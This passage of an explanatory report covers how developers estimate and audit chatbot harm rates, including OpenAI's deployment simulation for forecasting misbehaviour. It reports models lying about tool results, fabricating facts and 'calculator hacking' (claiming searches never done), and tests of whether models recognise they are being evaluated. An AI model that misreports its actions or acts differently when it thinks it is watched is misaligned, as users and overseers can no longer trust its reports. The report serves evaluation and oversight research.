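Repeated draws can also reveal errors that large-sample theory misses. When Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest made sampling depend very strongly on the risk score (*γ* = 4), the average estimate over 500 draws was 7.5% too high, although the bias was below 1% at *γ* = 2 or less. They attribute the larger bias to ratio estimates being unstable when the effective sample size is very small. They report bias, interval width and effective sample size for these draws, but not coverage, which a developer publishing intervals would also want to know.

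The main weakness of this check is that the developer writes the sampling rule for the simulation. If the simulated reviewers choose advice conversations at random, the correction by topic will look unbiased, whatever the real reviewers did. The developer can still simulate a suspected bias to see how much it would affect the results. If the simulated reviewers favour crisis conversations as in the hidden-selection example, the corrected rate averages 0.102% and only about 4% of the intervals contain the true rate. The simulation can't show whether the real reviewers had this preference.

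### Two designs for the same rate

The true harm rate of real traffic is unknown, but the developer can estimate it twice, with two different sampling designs. If both sets of sampling rates are right, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

Whenever Pinterest updates the model that produces its risk scores, Dobi and colleagues estimate prevalence with both the old and the new scores. Sometimes they also estimate it without scores, so that only views affect the sampling. The estimates have to agree within their statistical uncertainty. In production, they have seen modest changes in the width of the interval and no shifts in the level of the estimate.

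A shift in level would mean something was wrong with at least one design. For example, the software might have stored sampling rates based on the old scores while drawing samples with the new ones. Or the new model might give a new kind of content a score of zero, and if there were no minimum sampling rate, that content would have no chance of selection.

The developer should test the difference between the two estimates, not whether their intervals overlap. Suppose one design gives an estimate of 700 harmful conversations with a standard error of 96, and the other gives 1,100 with a standard error of 157. The intervals are 512 to 888 and 792 to 1,408, so they overlap. But the difference is 400, which is more than twice its standard error of √(96² + 157²), or about 184.

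For a rare harm, this check is weak unless both samples are large. If the developer in the running example compares the usual monitored sample with 43,000 conversations drawn uniformly, the standard errors of the two estimates are 96 and 125, and the standard error of their difference is about 158. The estimates have to differ by about 310 harmful conversations, or 44% of the true number, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The hidden selection of crisis conversations adds 320 to the expected difference, so the comparison would detect it only about half the time.

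As with Pinterest's audits of its experiment system, agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are free of shared errors. Both estimates use samples drawn from the same items, one with the old scores and one with the new, and the same language model labels both samples.

### An audit sample

The developer can check the corrected estimate against an *audit sample*, a uniform random sample of the traffic. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the sample's plain average is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, without weights or recorded features. An audit sample is therefore the most direct test for hidden selection.

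Suppose the developer draws 20,000 conversations from the running example. At the true rate of 0.070%, the audit should contain 14 harmful ones. The standard Poisson interval for a count of 14 runs from 7.65 to 23.5, which gives a harm rate between 0.038% and 0.117%.

That is enough to reject the plain average, because a rate of 0.26% would have produced about 52 harmful conversations. But the interval includes the biased estimate of 0.102%, which would have produced about 20. An audit may therefore detect a fourfold error but provide very little evidence about an error of 46%.

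The audit works only if reviewers can read every conversation it selects. Suppose users delete 1,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations before reviewers read them, and people are more likely to delete conversations that went badly. If the deleted ones include 7 of the 14 harmful conversations, the audit's estimate will be about half the true rate. The developer should therefore draw the sample soon after the conversations take place and report how many were missing.

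### How large does the audit need to be?

The audit size needed to distinguish two harm rates can be calculated from how much the count of harms varies by chance. Let *q* be the rate to be rejected (here 0.102%), *p* the true rate (here 0.070%), and *n* the audit size.

1. For a rare harm, the number of harmful conversations in the audit has a mean of *n* times the harm rate and a standard deviation equal to the square root of that mean.
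2. If the rate were *q*, the count would fall below *nq* − 1.96√(*nq*) in only 2.5% of audits. The developer rejects *q* when it does.
3. With the true rate *p*, the count stays below *np* + 0.84√(*np*) in 80% of audits.
4. To reject *q* in 80% of audits, the developer sets these two limits equal. Dividing by √*n* and rearranging gives

   √*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√*p*) / (*q* − *p*).

Here √*n* is 0.0849 / 0.00032, or 265, so the audit needs about 70,000 conversations, more than the 43,000 in the monitored sample it is supposed to check.

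| Audit size | Harmful expected at 0.070% | Harmful expected at 0.102% | Chance of rejecting 0.102% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14 | 20 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 28 | 41 | 55% |
| 70,000 | 49 | 71 | 79% |
| 90,000 | 63 | 92 | 90% |

The calculation treats the published 0.102% as a fixed number, so it applies to checking whether that figure is the true rate for that month. A developer may instead want to know whether the method is biased or was off by chance that month. This is harder to determine because the corrected estimate has its own standard error of about 98 harmful conversations. Allowing for that error raises the required audit to more than 200,000 conversations in a single month.

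Spreading the audit over several months requires far fewer reviews. If the bias persists, four monthly audits of 20,000 reviews each (80,000 in total) have a better than 80% chance of revealing it, because the random errors in the monthly estimates average out too.

The developer can reduce the number of reviews further by auditing only the topic where selection is in doubt. For personal advice, the biased estimate is 1.8% and the true rate is 1.0%. By the same formula, the audit needs about 1,900 conversations drawn at random from advice, compared with 70,000 from all traffic. A uniform audit spends 96% of its reviews on the other two topics, where selection isn't biasing the estimates. But the narrower audit only works if the developer suspects the right topic, so it makes sense to keep a small uniform sample as well.

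If the usual automatic grader labels the audited conversations, the audit tests the sampling but not the labels. If experts label them, the audit tests both, but a disagreement between the audit and the corrected rate could come from either. The developer can separate the two sources of error by also running the usual grader on the same conversations.

### Forecasts scored after release

A harm rate is often used as a prediction, such as how the next model will behave in use. The developer can record the prediction and later compare it with what happened. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". Their *deployment simulation*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed test of this idea on a chatbot's traffic.

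The simulation takes conversations with the current model and replaces the last answer with one from the new model:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Use automatic graders to label each response for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with each label is the forecast.
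4. After release, run the same graders on real traffic with the new model and compare the rates.

The method regenerates only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. They also checked whether the model could recognise the simulation as a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional test cases.

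They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing facts or tool results, but included signs that the model thought it was being tested.

The main test compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with outcomes from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, calls the forecasts pre-registered without noting that the final ones were made after release.

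The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

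The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

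### Did the forecasts beat a simple guess?

Across 60 category-model pairs, including retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation overstates how well the simulation predicts harm rates, because the categories differ so much in frequency. Any forecast that treats fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

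Williams and colleagues scored these two forecasts by how probable each made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the data did not support their hypothesis that it would beat the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.66). An earlier version of the comparison had looked more favourable to the simulation, partly because it mistakenly used 74 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. The team corrected the mistake and published all versions of the result.

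The paper defends the method by arguing that large changes matter most. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight. This is encouraging, but a developer can't know which categories changed until after release. Selecting these categories also puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, because by definition it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them.

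The comparison with difficult test prompts is stronger evidence for the simulation. OpenAI's existing tests use real prompts that previously caused misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where both methods made predictions and the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

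The team also looked for misbehaviour outside the 20 categories. A new kind that occurred in about one in 35,000 responses would appear on average 20 times in 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The automated audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic. This rules out a new kind at that rate only if the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, which the team assumed.

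### Where the errors came from

A wrong forecast could mean that users brought different conversations to the new model, or that the simulation failed to reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release:

- The difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations and its measured rate comes from the *environment*, such as tools that behave differently in the simulation.
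- The difference between its simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own comes from the *conversation mix*.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that differed from the production system, and says it has since fixed this. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove both are small. The team also suggests using the most recent conversations, because rates vary within a deployment.

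This result is fairly good news for anyone correcting a harm rate for changes in traffic. Between these two models, differences in the conversations caused much smaller errors than differences in the test environment. But both models were versions of the same chat product, and a new tool that attracted new kinds of use could change the mix of conversations far more.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, because they edit files and call outside services. OpenAI tested a simulation in which another language model imitated the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original task record, the code and past tool responses, a second model could barely tell simulated runs from real ones. It picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without that access.

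OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that forecast, OpenAI would have to count the same kind of flags in Astra's real use.

### Public conversations instead of private traffic

Outside researchers can't draw from OpenAI's traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The team regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

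A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), compares predictions from public chat data with the real rates for five models. The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to tool use and agent work than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

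Weighting might reduce some of this error. If OpenAI published the share of its traffic on each topic, researchers could post-stratify WildChat to match. But weighting can't account for long sessions with modern tools if WildChat contains nothing like them.

### What forecast and outcome have in common

The same graders label the simulated and real responses, which makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. Suppose the true rate of some misbehaviour is 5 in 100,000 both before and after release, and the graders wrongly flag another 10 in 100,000. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 15 in 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are three times the true rate.

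Uneven monitoring can produce the same bias every month. If reviewers always oversample users in crisis, the developer in the running example can forecast a harm rate of 0.102% for next month, measure 0.102%, and never learn that the true rate is 0.070%.

OpenAI's test avoids that problem by sampling conversations uniformly from the traffic it includes, so it needs no weights. It therefore does not show how well a weighted estimate would predict real use. A uniform sample also misses very rare harm, and OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the resulting bias, but they have not tested this.
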